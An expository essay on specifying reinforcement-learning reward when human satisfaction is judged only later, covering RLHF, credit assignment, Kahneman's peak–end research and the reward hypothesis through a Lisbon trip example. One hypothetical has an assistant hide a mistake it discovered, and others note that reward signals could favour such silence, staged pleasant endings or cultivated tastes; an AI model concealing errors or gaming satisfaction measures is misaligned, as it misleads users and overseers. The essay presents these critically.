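# Specifying reward when human satisfaction is known only later

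## Reward, return and a judgement that comes late

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the system receives after it acts, and the system changes its behaviour to make high numbers more likely. In a board game the rules determine this number, but no such rules exist for much of what people ask of AI assistants. Someone who wanted help planning a journey, choosing a car or getting through a divorce can often judge the help only afterwards, as a whole, and in light of circumstances the assistant may not have known.

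Most research in the field assumes that a numerical reward is already available. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) distinguishes between where reward comes from and how to maximise it, and argues that it comes from people, who have to turn an opinion about good behaviour into something a machine can compute. This is hard even when they can form the opinion immediately, and harder when they can form it only later.

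### A trip planned over ten messages

A woman wants to take her father to Lisbon for a week and asks an AI assistant to plan the trip. In the third of its ten messages, the assistant recommends a cheap hotel with a view, at the top of a steep street. In the sixth it picks a flight with a short connection, and in the ninth it persuades her to leave two days empty. She books everything that evening and is pleased with the plan, but she hasn't taken the trip yet. A month later, after the trip, she gives the plan 8 out of 10. The empty days were the best part. The steep street was a misery because her father has a bad knee, which she had not thought to mention.

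Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, describe any problem of this kind as an exchange between an *agent*, which makes the decisions, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. Here the assistant is the agent, and the traveller, the airline and the weather are all part of the environment. Each message the assistant sends is an *action*. The *state* is the information the agent has when it acts, and Sutton and Barto require it to include everything about the past that affects the future. In a conversation, that means the whole exchange so far. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on chatbots, the state is likewise the full history and the action is the next message. In *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, each reply also depends on everything said before it.

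A *policy* assigns a probability to each action the agent might take in each state. A language model is a policy, since it assigns a probability to every message it could send next. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. Here it runs from the traveller's first request to her score a month later.

The agent receives a reward after every action. In the simplest version of the example the first nine messages earn 0 and the tenth earns 8. The *return* from a given point onward is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a *discount* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later ones count for less:

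G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ⁹R₁₀

With γ = 0.9, the return from the first message is 0.9⁹ × 8, or about 3.1, and from the tenth it is 8. With γ = 0, the first nine messages would have a return of zero, and the agent would learn nothing about them. With γ = 1, all ten have a return of 8. The discount applies per step, and Sutton and Barto point out that steps need not be equal stretches of real time. The month in which the trip takes place is a single step, so the formula treats it the same as the half-minute between two messages.

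The agent aims for a high *expected* return, the average over all the trips its policy might lead to. One trip proves little, since a strike at the airport can spoil a good plan. So the learning algorithm runs the policy many times and compares each return with the average. Suppose trips that begin like this one average about 6. Because this trip scored 8, the algorithm makes all ten messages a little more likely in similar conversations, including the one about the hotel on the steep street. If a trip scores 4, the algorithm makes its messages a little less likely. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, outlines the same method and notes a weakness. When rewards are rare and the sequence of actions is long, it is hard to tell which actions earned them.

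Averaging over many trips eventually solves this problem. The *value* of an action in a state is the average return that follows it if the policy then carries on as usual. Suppose trips with the hilltop hotel average 5.8, trips with a plainer hotel by the station average 6.0, and the policy recommends each half the time. The state before message three is then worth 5.9. The hilltop hotel's *advantage*, its value minus the value of the state, is −0.1, so over many trips the policy becomes less likely to recommend it. Sutton and Barto note that averages of this kind approach the true values as the number of visits to a state grows without limit. A chess program can revisit states by playing against itself, but travellers hardly ever repeat one another's conversations, and every trip to Lisbon takes a month. A practical system therefore has to use a neural network to generalise from similar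 states, with far fewer returns to learn from.

### A reward model learned from comparisons

The usual way round the shortage is to train a second model to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the reward. The modern form of this idea goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They were interested in tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where people can easily recognise success but don't know how to write it as a function of a robot's sensor readings.

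Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. A policy acted in a simulated world. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and chose the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to score each step so that the clips people preferred had higher totals. The policy then trained on those scores as if they were rewards from the environment. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores.

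The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives plan A a score of *a* and plan B a score of *b*, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

For scores of 2 and 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks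 B, so a less probable choice changes the scores more.

The scores therefore have no natural zero, which matters a good deal for satisfaction. One of two dreadful plans still wins the comparison, and a score of 2 doesn't indicate whether anybody would be content with the plan.

The method worked well on the tasks tested in 2017. With 700 human comparisons per task, the learned reward nearly matched the true one on eight simulated robotics problems. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time and didn't require anyone to define a backflip. However, people had to keep providing comparisons during training. When the team collected them only at the start, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.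 How much the evaluators could see also mattered. They answered in three to five seconds, with everything relevant on the screen, but Christiano and colleagues still suspected that short clips of the game Qbert were too confusing to judge.

Developers later applied the idea to language models, calling it *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of its answers and use these to train a reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. An episode is usually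 a single answer, with no discounting. The procedure suits questions without a correct answer. For example, Lambert had two chatbots each write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and neither poem is objectively better.

If standard RLHF were used for the trip, an evaluator would compare two versions of message three and pick the better one. The evaluator could do this within a minute, without going to Lisbon or knowing about the father's knee.

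### Late, about the whole, and dependent on context

The traveller's 8 is hard to learn from for several reasons, which people often treat as one. The effect of each reason is easier to see if we change the example so that only that reason remains.

Suppose the assistant had sent a single message, naming one hotel, and the traveller had told it everything relevant beforehand. Her score would still arrive a month later, but it would apply to that one action, so the mathematics above would not change. Because of the delay, each round of improvement would take a month, the developer might have replaced the policy before the scores came in, and some travellers would never reply.

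Even if the score arrives immediately after the ten messages, the learner has only one number from which to work out how much each message contributed. This problem is called *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli et al., 2023) found that researchers share an intuitive notion of credit but define it mathematically in different ways. It describes a trade-off between how well a measure of credit guides improvement and how easily a system can learn it from experience. An action's causal influence is a reliable guide but very hard to learn, while its expected return is easier to learn but captures only a statistical association.

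Emotional support has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) notes that measuring one step after a reply attributes the change cleanly but can miss later effects, whereas measuring over many steps catches those effects but mixes in the influence of later replies. A model that scores whole conversations well also may not score single messages well. It could predict the traveller's 8 quite accurately and still be wrong about message three. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) studied systems that learn from comparisons of whole trajectories or segments and then use the resulting model to score single steps. They argue that this mismatch badly degrades credit assignment, and their own method, which scores segments throughout, did better on simulated robot tasks.

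The father's knee is a separate problem, which would arise even with one message and an immediate judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's judgements but never reaches the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but seriously harms those who need the money.

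Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when people disagree like this, a reward model that learns from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by *Borda count*, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the others, and it doesn't reflect how much each person cares. In the Lisbon example, suppose 80% of travellers walk easily and rate a trip with the hilltop hotel 7 and one with the station hotel 6, while the other 20% rate them 1 and 6. The averages are 5.8 and 6.0, so a learner that works from scores prefers the station hotel. If each traveller compares the two hotels instead, the hilltop hotel wins 80% of the time and the reward model ranks it first. More comparisons of the same kind would only strengthen that ranking.

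The assistant could have discovered some of the hidden context. If it had asked whether anyone in the party has trouble walking, the knee would have been part of the state. No question would have uncovered the airport strike, because it had not happened yet. A learner can average over bad luck like the strike, but the traveller's score does not show which kind of hidden context affected it.

### Rare reward and reward that nobody can write down

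A reward is *sparse* when it is zero almost everywhere, but it can still be well defined. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Learning from sparse rewards is slow. Mathewson cites the OpenAI team that trained a system to play the video game Dota. When the team rewarded only winning and penalised only losing, the system learned about ten times more slowly than it did with extra rewards along the way. It still learned, and playing more games makes up for the slower learning.

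Conversations can also have rewards of this type. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), the user reveals a problem piece by piece over several turns, and only the final response earns a reward. A program gives 1 for a correct answer, or for declining to answer when the problem has no solution, and 0 otherwise. Like the trip, the conversation has many turns and one number at the end, but the program can score any response the model might produce, as often as training requires.

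The reward for the trip is *unspecified*, meaning that nobody, not even the traveller, can write down the function that turns the record of a journey into her score. She can supply its value only for the one trip she took. More computing power lets a chess program play more games, but it can't produce more trips to Lisbon for travellers to score. A reward model gives the learner a function it can query at will, but that function predicts people's choices.

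Lateness, sparseness and lack of specification can each occur without the others:

| Task | Late | Sparse | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, scored by the result | No | Yes | No |
| One product recommendation, scored by whether the buyer returns the product within 30 days | Yes | No | No |
| A simulated backflip, scored by people who compare clips | No | No | Yes |
| The Lisbon trip, scored by the traveller a month later | Yes | Yes | Yes |

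It is unclear whether the traveller who says 8 is reporting how the days felt, how she remembers them, or whether she got what she wanted. It is also unclear whether ten separate rewards can add up to what she reports, whether a designer could write them by hand without leaving gaps for the assistant to exploit, and how many trips a learner would need to estimate the effect of message three. A developer might instead use her mood on the evening she booked, the guess of an evaluator who imagines the trip, or a checklist that another AI model grades, but each would need some evidence that it tracks what she says a month later. An assistant that plans her holidays for years may also change what she enjoys, and then it is uncertain whose satisfaction the reward should measure.

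## Three things called satisfaction

The traveller's 8 might mean any of three things, all of which people call "satisfaction". The three usually agree, so one word is enough for everyday use, but one can rise while another falls.

*Momentary feeling* is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is while it lasts. *Remembered evaluation* is a person's later judgement of the whole experience. *Fulfilment of aims* means that what the person wanted to happen did happen. Fulfilment is a fact about the world, so a person can be wrong about whether it happened.

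### Experienced and remembered utility

Much of the research separating feeling from memory is by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes an outcome's *decision utility*, its weight in people's choices, from its *experienced utility*, how good or bad it feels. Economists usually infer decision utility from choices and ignore experienced utility. The paper's counterexample is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so his choices imply that the toasters are equally good. The comparisons used to train a reward model are also choices, and they can mislead in the same way.

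Experienced utility comes in several forms. *Instant utility* is the feeling at one moment, which a person can report on a dial. *Remembered utility* is a person's later report of how pleasant or painful the whole episode was. *Total utility* is what the episode adds up to, and somebody has to calculate it from the moment-by-moment record. Kahneman and colleagues derive the calculation from three conditions:

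- Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- Improving any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that anyone who accepts all three must rank episodes by

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that equals 0 at the neutral point and never falls as u rises. If equal differences in score mean equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary and the total is a sum of u(t) over time. Unlike the return in reinforcement learning, the total has no discount, and the order of the moments makes no difference.

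Philosophers have treated each sense of satisfaction as an account of what makes a life go well. *Hedonism* holds that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, which makes momentary feeling the basic quantity. *Life-satisfaction* theories hold that wellbeing is a person's own favourable judgement of their life as a whole. This judgement is close to remembered evaluation but broader than remembered utility, because someone can be glad they did something they didn't enjoy. *Desire-satisfaction* theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever learn that they got it.

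In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin uses theories of this kind to test what an AI system should aim at, asking whether a life that scored highly on the proposed measure would be good for the person living it. Many philosophers think that a life of simulated pleasures inside Robert Nozick's imagined "experience machine" would not be good for the person, so Butlin is wary of any target that would rate it highly. Some philosophers instead list goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, which count regardless of what the person feels or wants. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin don't claim that pleasure is all that matters. Their formula applies once somebody has decided, on other grounds, that experience is the right thing to measure.

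### Two good days and a mediocre one

Suppose a traveller scores each day of a short trip, with 0 for a day that feels neither good nor bad and 10 for the best day imaginable. Two days at 9 total 18. A third day at 5 is still pleasant, so it raises the total to 23. The *peak–end rule* predicts that people remember an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. That average is 9 for the two-day trip and (9 + 5) / 2, or 7, for the three-day trip.

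| Daily scores | Total | Plain average | Peak–end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 9, 9, 5 | 23 | 7.7 | 7 |

An assistant that maximises the total should book the third day, while one that maximises the memory should send her home.

The totals depend on which score counts as neutral. If a score of 5 meant "neither good nor bad", the days would count as 4, 4 and 0, and the third would add nothing. If neutral were 6, the third day would make the trip worse. Because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, adding them up can't show whether a longer trip is better.

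Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, tested the rule on 32 students with plotless film clips, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation). Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times that length, and each student saw only one. The students moved a slider to show how they felt while watching, then rated the whole clip. Peak and end feelings together correlated with these ratings at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for peak and end, the clip's length had almost no correlation with the rating (0.06 and −0.02), which they call *duration neglect*. Students rated the long clip of waves on a beach 45 out of 100 and the short one 51, even though the long one stayed pleasant throughout. Only 16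 students saw each version.

The pattern also appeared in a Toronto hospital, where patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, but their length varied a great deal. According to Kahneman and colleagues, length had a correlation of only 0.03 with patients' later ratings of the total pain, compared with 0.67 for the peak–end average. In a second study, of 682 patients, doctors left the colonoscope in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before it, and that half remembered the procedure more favourably than the other patients did.

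In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues then tested whether people would choose the longer pain. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C. They rated their discomfort during the trials on a 15-point scale. It fell by an average of 2.65 points in the last 30 seconds, but the water was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Seventeen correctly judged it to be longer. When the experiment was repeated without these ratings, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

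The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to the first group's choices, would score the longer trial higher by the natural logarithm of 22/10, or 0.79. The preference for the longer trial seems to depend on judging from memory. The 1997 paper mentions unpublished experiments in which people who compared descriptions of the two trials almost always picked the shorter one.

### How far the rule holds

The peak–end rule has held up fairly well. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak–end scores and later evaluations. Duration had almost no effect. However, the plain average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as peak and end did. In the example above, the plain average also falls when the traveller adds the third day, so the conflict with the total remains even if the peak–end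 rule isn't exactly right, as long as people look back by averaging their experiences rather than adding them up. *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, supports this. The average, the peak and the end each helped to predict remembered discomfort, but the total did not.

Findings from everyday life are less consistent than those from cold-water experiments. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed 131,575 reports from 1,889 people in their daily lives. Peaks and ends had a disproportionate influence on later judgements, but the effect varied with the wording of the question and with whether a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week. In *Memorable meals*, the worst meal predicted how much people remembered enjoying their food, while the best and the last did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient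 trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises an earlier study of whole days in three countries, in which people largely ignored how the day ended when judging it. The best predictor of their judgement was their average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted.

According to the same summary, the rule weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, when people begin to rely more on general knowledge about the event than on remembered detail. The Lisbon score arrives after a month, within that window. But the evidence conflicts, because the worst and final moments still predicted the colonoscopy patients' ratings a month later.

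It is also unclear what counts as the end of a relationship that lasts for months. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which strangers talked over several sessions. Feelings during the last conversation closely matched the overall evaluation among people who believed the relationship was over, but did not match it among those who expected to meet again. Someone who talks to an assistant every day may have no ending for the rule to apply to.

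### A hidden failure and a hard walk

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's father wants to see the house where his parents lived before they emigrated. The assistant confuses two streets with similar names, discovers the mistake after she has booked, and doesn't tell her. Father and daughter take photographs outside the wrong house and have the best afternoon of the week, and she rates the trip 9.

The afternoon felt wonderful and she remembers it that way, but the trip did not achieve its aim. A hedonist would see nothing wrong as long as nobody finds out. If she learns the truth a year later, she will rate the trip lower, though how she felt during it will not have changed. Some life-satisfaction theories would not count her original rating of 9, because they count only informed judgements. A desire theorist would say the trip failed when they went to the wrong street. A training signal based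 on her mood or her uninformed rating would reward visiting the wrong house as much as the right one, and would reward silence about the mistake more than an apology for it.

Another traveller asks for something challenging, and the assistant suggests a six-day walk along the coast. It rains, she gets blisters, and no day scores above 4. Two months later she calls it the best thing she did all year. A peak–end average of those scores can't exceed 4, so she must be basing her judgment on something else, perhaps pride at having finished. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things*, a paper on extreme sports, notes that even Kahneman never equated the sum of people's momentary feelings with the memory they keep.

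If this traveller set out to test herself, the walk met her aim and she remembers it well, but a system that tracked her mood would have sent her home on the second day. Suppose instead that she had asked for a rest and came to like the walk only afterwards. Then the assistant ignored her aim, and she approves because of a taste she acquired on the walk. It is hard to say whether her approval excuses the recommendation, and harder when a system can cultivate the tastes it will later be scored on.

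### The same walk on two afternoons

The value of a recommendation can also change within one trip. Suppose an assistant suggests an afternoon walk up a steep hill to a castle instead of reading a book in a café. Kahneman and colleagues use almost the same example, in which the relative value of a strenuous walk and a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer.

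Suppose the traveller would rate the walk 8 and the café 5 after a morning on a train, but 3 and 7 after a morning on foot. If both mornings are equally common, the walk averages 5.5 and the café 6. An assistant without information about her morning will always recommend the café, which on train days she will rate 3 points lower than the walk. An assistant with that information can recommend the better option each time. Her aims matter too. If she came to see the castle and it closes tomorrow, the walk may be worth doing even if she is tired.

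The formula for total utility still works in this example because it adds up feelings, and the 3 already includes the tired legs. Adding up fixed values for activities would fail. It remains open whether rewards for single actions can be added in the same way.

### Companions over a month and a year

The different senses of satisfaction diverge when people use AI companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act warmer and more eager for friendship, or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, half about their emotional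 lives and half about UK policy.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The researchers measured mood only in the group that discussed personal matters. In that group, the relationship-seeking versions left people 2.5 points more positive on average over the month, but the benefit faded with repeated sessions.

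Participants also filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on these measures. For emotional health, the estimate was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so the trial is unlikely to have missed a sizeable benefit. Yet people who had used relationship-seeking AI were sadder when each week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking". A developer who treated the wish to return as satisfaction would have missed the fall in enjoyment.

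The trial tested the effect of warmth. Everyone in it talked to an AI, so the randomised comparison can't show how AI company compares with none. Participants were also paid members of the general public, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had engaged more at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and those who were more engaged at that point tended to have lower wellbeing. The indirect associations between initial engagement and later wellbeing were small, at −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale.

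Zhang and colleagues attribute the link mainly to less time with other people, but their estimates support this only weakly. The indirect association through time spent in person was −0.02, while the remaining direct association was larger, at −0.05 or −0.06, but not statistically significant. They measured time with others only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so loneliness may have led people to the app. About 63% of the original group dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this but could not account for differences they didn't measure.

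Their wellbeing scale also mixes senses of satisfaction. It includes "I am satisfied with my life", which is a judgment, and "I feel good most of the time", which reports a feeling. Two people could therefore get the same score for different reasons.

### When to collect the signal

A developer who wants to reward momentary feeling has to measure it while the consequences unfold. The traveller's mood on the evening she books is a feeling about a plan, so the developer would need to ask her in Lisbon, several times a day, perhaps by messaging her phone. Live reports avoid the distortions of memory and show which parts of the week went well. In the laboratory, reporting feelings live hardly changed people's later evaluations. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) also argue for measuring experience because people predict their own feelings badly, underestimating how far they will adapt to new circumstances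 and exaggerating the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Developers usually collect preferences after single conversations, when friendliness is most appealing, and Kirk and colleagues conclude from the companion trial that such early data overestimate how much people will like friendliness in the long run.

Remembered evaluation can be collected only after the episode ends. It is worth collecting soon afterwards and again some weeks later, because the basis of the judgement may change. The argument for using it is that people decide from memory whether to travel or use the assistant again, and Kahneman and colleagues point out that remembered utility is the only kind people can learn to maximise from experience. A verdict on the whole episode can also reflect what the parts meant, as with the coastal walk. However, an assistant rewarded for memories could learn to arrange a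 pleasant last evening and neglect the days before it. Doctors face a similar temptation with the extra minute of colonoscopy, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines its ethics. It may help to ask separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest.

To measure fulfilment of aims, the developer needs a record of what the person wanted before the assistant acted, and must check the outcome against it once the facts are known. Of the three measures, only this one would have caught the wrong house. It also guards against rewarding a system for making people want more of it and then satisfying that want. Its weakness is that people state their aims incompletely, as the traveller did when she didn't mention her father's knee, and sometimes change their minds for good reasons. The check need not rely on the traveller,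 because records may contain facts she doesn't know. A map and an old address would have shown that she was standing in the wrong street, even though she would have given the assistant full marks that afternoon.

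## Can satisfaction be a sum of rewards for single actions?

Suppose a developer has decided which kind of satisfaction to measure and can collect a traveller's score for each trip. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a sum of rewards, so the developer needs rewards for single actions that add up to that score, or whose sums at least rank trips as the traveller would.

### The reward hypothesis

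Most of the field assumes that such rewards exist. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

Its defenders now apply it to AI assistants. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that if human judges score a system's actions before seeing the consequences, the system can't discover strategies that the judges underrate. Silver and Sutton want reward to come from the consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, exam results, or report that a cake tasted good. A neural network would turn these signals and the user's stated goal into a single number, and users' reports of satisfaction would correct the network over time.

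The hypothesis does not equate reward with pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, illustrates the difference with an athlete who endures painful training to reach a later goal. So the wet, blistering coastal walk is not a counterexample, because a reward function could score it highly however the walker felt. The hypothesis does have critics within the field. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three assumptions that have shaped the subject. The hard part for satisfaction is expressing it as a sum of rewards for single actions.

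### Two hotels that have to match

A traveller splits a week between two towns, and an assistant books a hotel in each. Every hotel is either a beach hotel or a city hotel. The traveller is satisfied (1) if both hotels are the same type and dissatisfied (0) if they aren't.

Suppose each choice had its own fixed reward. Let b₁ and c₁ be the rewards for a beach hotel and a city hotel in the first town, and b₂ and c₂ the rewards in the second. Then:

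- beach, beach: b₁ + b₂ = 1
- city, city: c₁ + c₂ = 1
- beach, city: b₁ + c₂ = 0
- city, beach: c₁ + b₂ = 0

The first two lines add up to b₁ + b₂ + c₁ + c₂ = 2, while the last two add up to b₁ + b₂ + c₁ + c₂ = 0, so no such rewards exist. A fixed discount can't help, because it would only multiply b₂ and c₂ by the same number. Dropping the exact scores and requiring only that matching trips score higher than mismatched ones doesn't help either. The first pair of trips would then have to total more than the second pair, which is impossible because both pairs contain the same four rewards.

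A developer who needed the assistant to find only one good trip could use rewards for single bookings. If each beach hotel earns 1 and each city hotel earns 0, a trip with two beach hotels scores highest, with a total of 2. But a mismatched trip then scores 1, while a trip with two city hotels scores 0. If the beach hotels in the first town are full, the assistant will book a city hotel there and a beach hotel in the second town, even though the traveller dislikes mismatched trips.

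The repair is to let the second reward depend on the first choice. The first hotel earns 0, and the second earns 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general formula. If *h* is the history so far, *t* is the next step and *u* is the score of a history, the reward for the step is the change in score:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

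If each action's reward is the change in score, a trip whose score goes from 0 to 6, then 5, then 8 has rewards of 6, −1 and 3, which add up to 8. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same subtraction to language models. When the state is the whole text so far, any score for a complete answer can be written as a sum of such differences. The intermediate scores cancel, so they can be any numbers. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0 and 8 would give rewards of 0, 0 and 8. The formula therefore guarantees a sum but doesn't determine which action deserves the credit.

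A reward that depends on the whole history also takes many more values to specify. A trip with ten two-way choices needs 20 fixed rewards, two per choice. If the last reward can depend on everything before it, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories to score, and with five options per choice there are almost ten million. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward in general requires a complete memory of the past, which a real system or observer may not have.

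### Five conditions on a preference

A reward that depends only on the latest step is called a *Markov reward*. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from a person's preferences between histories. Because the same plan can turn out in different ways, they also include preferences between lotteries over histories.

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. When all four hold, there is a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the person does. Such a function is enough to define the history-dependent reward above. Each of the four conditions is somewhat doubtful when applied to satisfaction.

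*Completeness* requires that the person can compare any two options, even if only to say that they are equally good. The Lisbon traveller may be unable to compare a restful week alone with a week showing her father his parents' old house. This is different from being indifferent, because a small discount on one trip would then be enough for her to choose it. If she can't compare the trips, she may still be unable to choose after the discount. Asking her to score each trip out of 10 hides this problem, since any two numbers can be compared.

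*Transitivity* requires that someone who likes trip A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. A traveller who judges each pair of trips by whatever differs most between them could violate this by preferring A to B for the view, B to C for the food and C to A for the price. The pairwise comparisons used to train reward models can contain such cycles, which scores cannot represent.

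*Independence* concerns chance. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Suppose she wants the best expected score, as long as her father's risk of a fall stays at or below 10%:

| Plan | Expected score | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10% |
| B | 8 | 20% |
| C | 5 | 0% |
| Coin flip between A and C | 5.5 | 5% |
| Coin flip between B and C | 6.5 | 10% |

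She prefers A to B because B exceeds her risk limit. But both coin flips are within that limit, and she prefers the one that includes B. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that goals with this kind of limit can violate independence.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It fails if she would refuse any chance of her father's death, however small, in return for a nicer trip. Few people are this strict, since they accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they take a taxi to the airport.

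Kahneman and other psychologists have found that people's choices often depart from this theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can have consistent goals but pursue them badly. This reply is less helpful for late judgements, because the traveller's score is itself what the reward has to match. If the score breaks the conditions, no reward will match it.

The fifth condition is about time, and Bowling and colleagues call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Together with the other four, it holds if and only if there are fixed rewards *r* and discounts γ such that

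u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here *t* is the first step and *h* is everything after it. The discount lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. An early event can therefore shrink or eliminate the difference between two continuations, but cannot reverse it. The researchers have also published a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The varying discount can handle some goals that seem impossible to express as a sum of rewards. Suppose a trip counts only if the father sees the house and then gets home in time for a wedding. A designer can set the discount to 0 if he misses the house, so that nothing afterwards counts, and give a reward of 1 for reaching the wedding. The total is then 1 only when both happen. The discount can't handle the matching hotels, because the first choice reverses the ranking of the options for the second. A beach hotel is better than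 a city hotel after a beach hotel, but worse after a city hotel. The castle walk poses the same problem, since it beats the café only after a morning on the train.

Remembered evaluation cannot be a sum of rewards either if people judge a trip by the average of its days. One day at 9 has a better average than two days at 9 and 8, which average 8.5. If a day at 5 comes before each, the ranking reverses, because the shorter trip now averages 7 and the longer one 7.3. Averaging works when all trips last equally long, because the average is then the total divided by a constant. The peak–end rule, which averages the best day and the last day, fails even then. Days of 9 and 6 score 7.5 and beat two days at 7, but after an opening day of 10 they lose by 8 to 8.5, because the 9 is no longer the peak.

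Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's total utility is a sum over time, so it meets the requirement that satisfaction be additive. However, it adds up feelings rather than rewards for the actions an assistant chooses.

### Three ways to define a task

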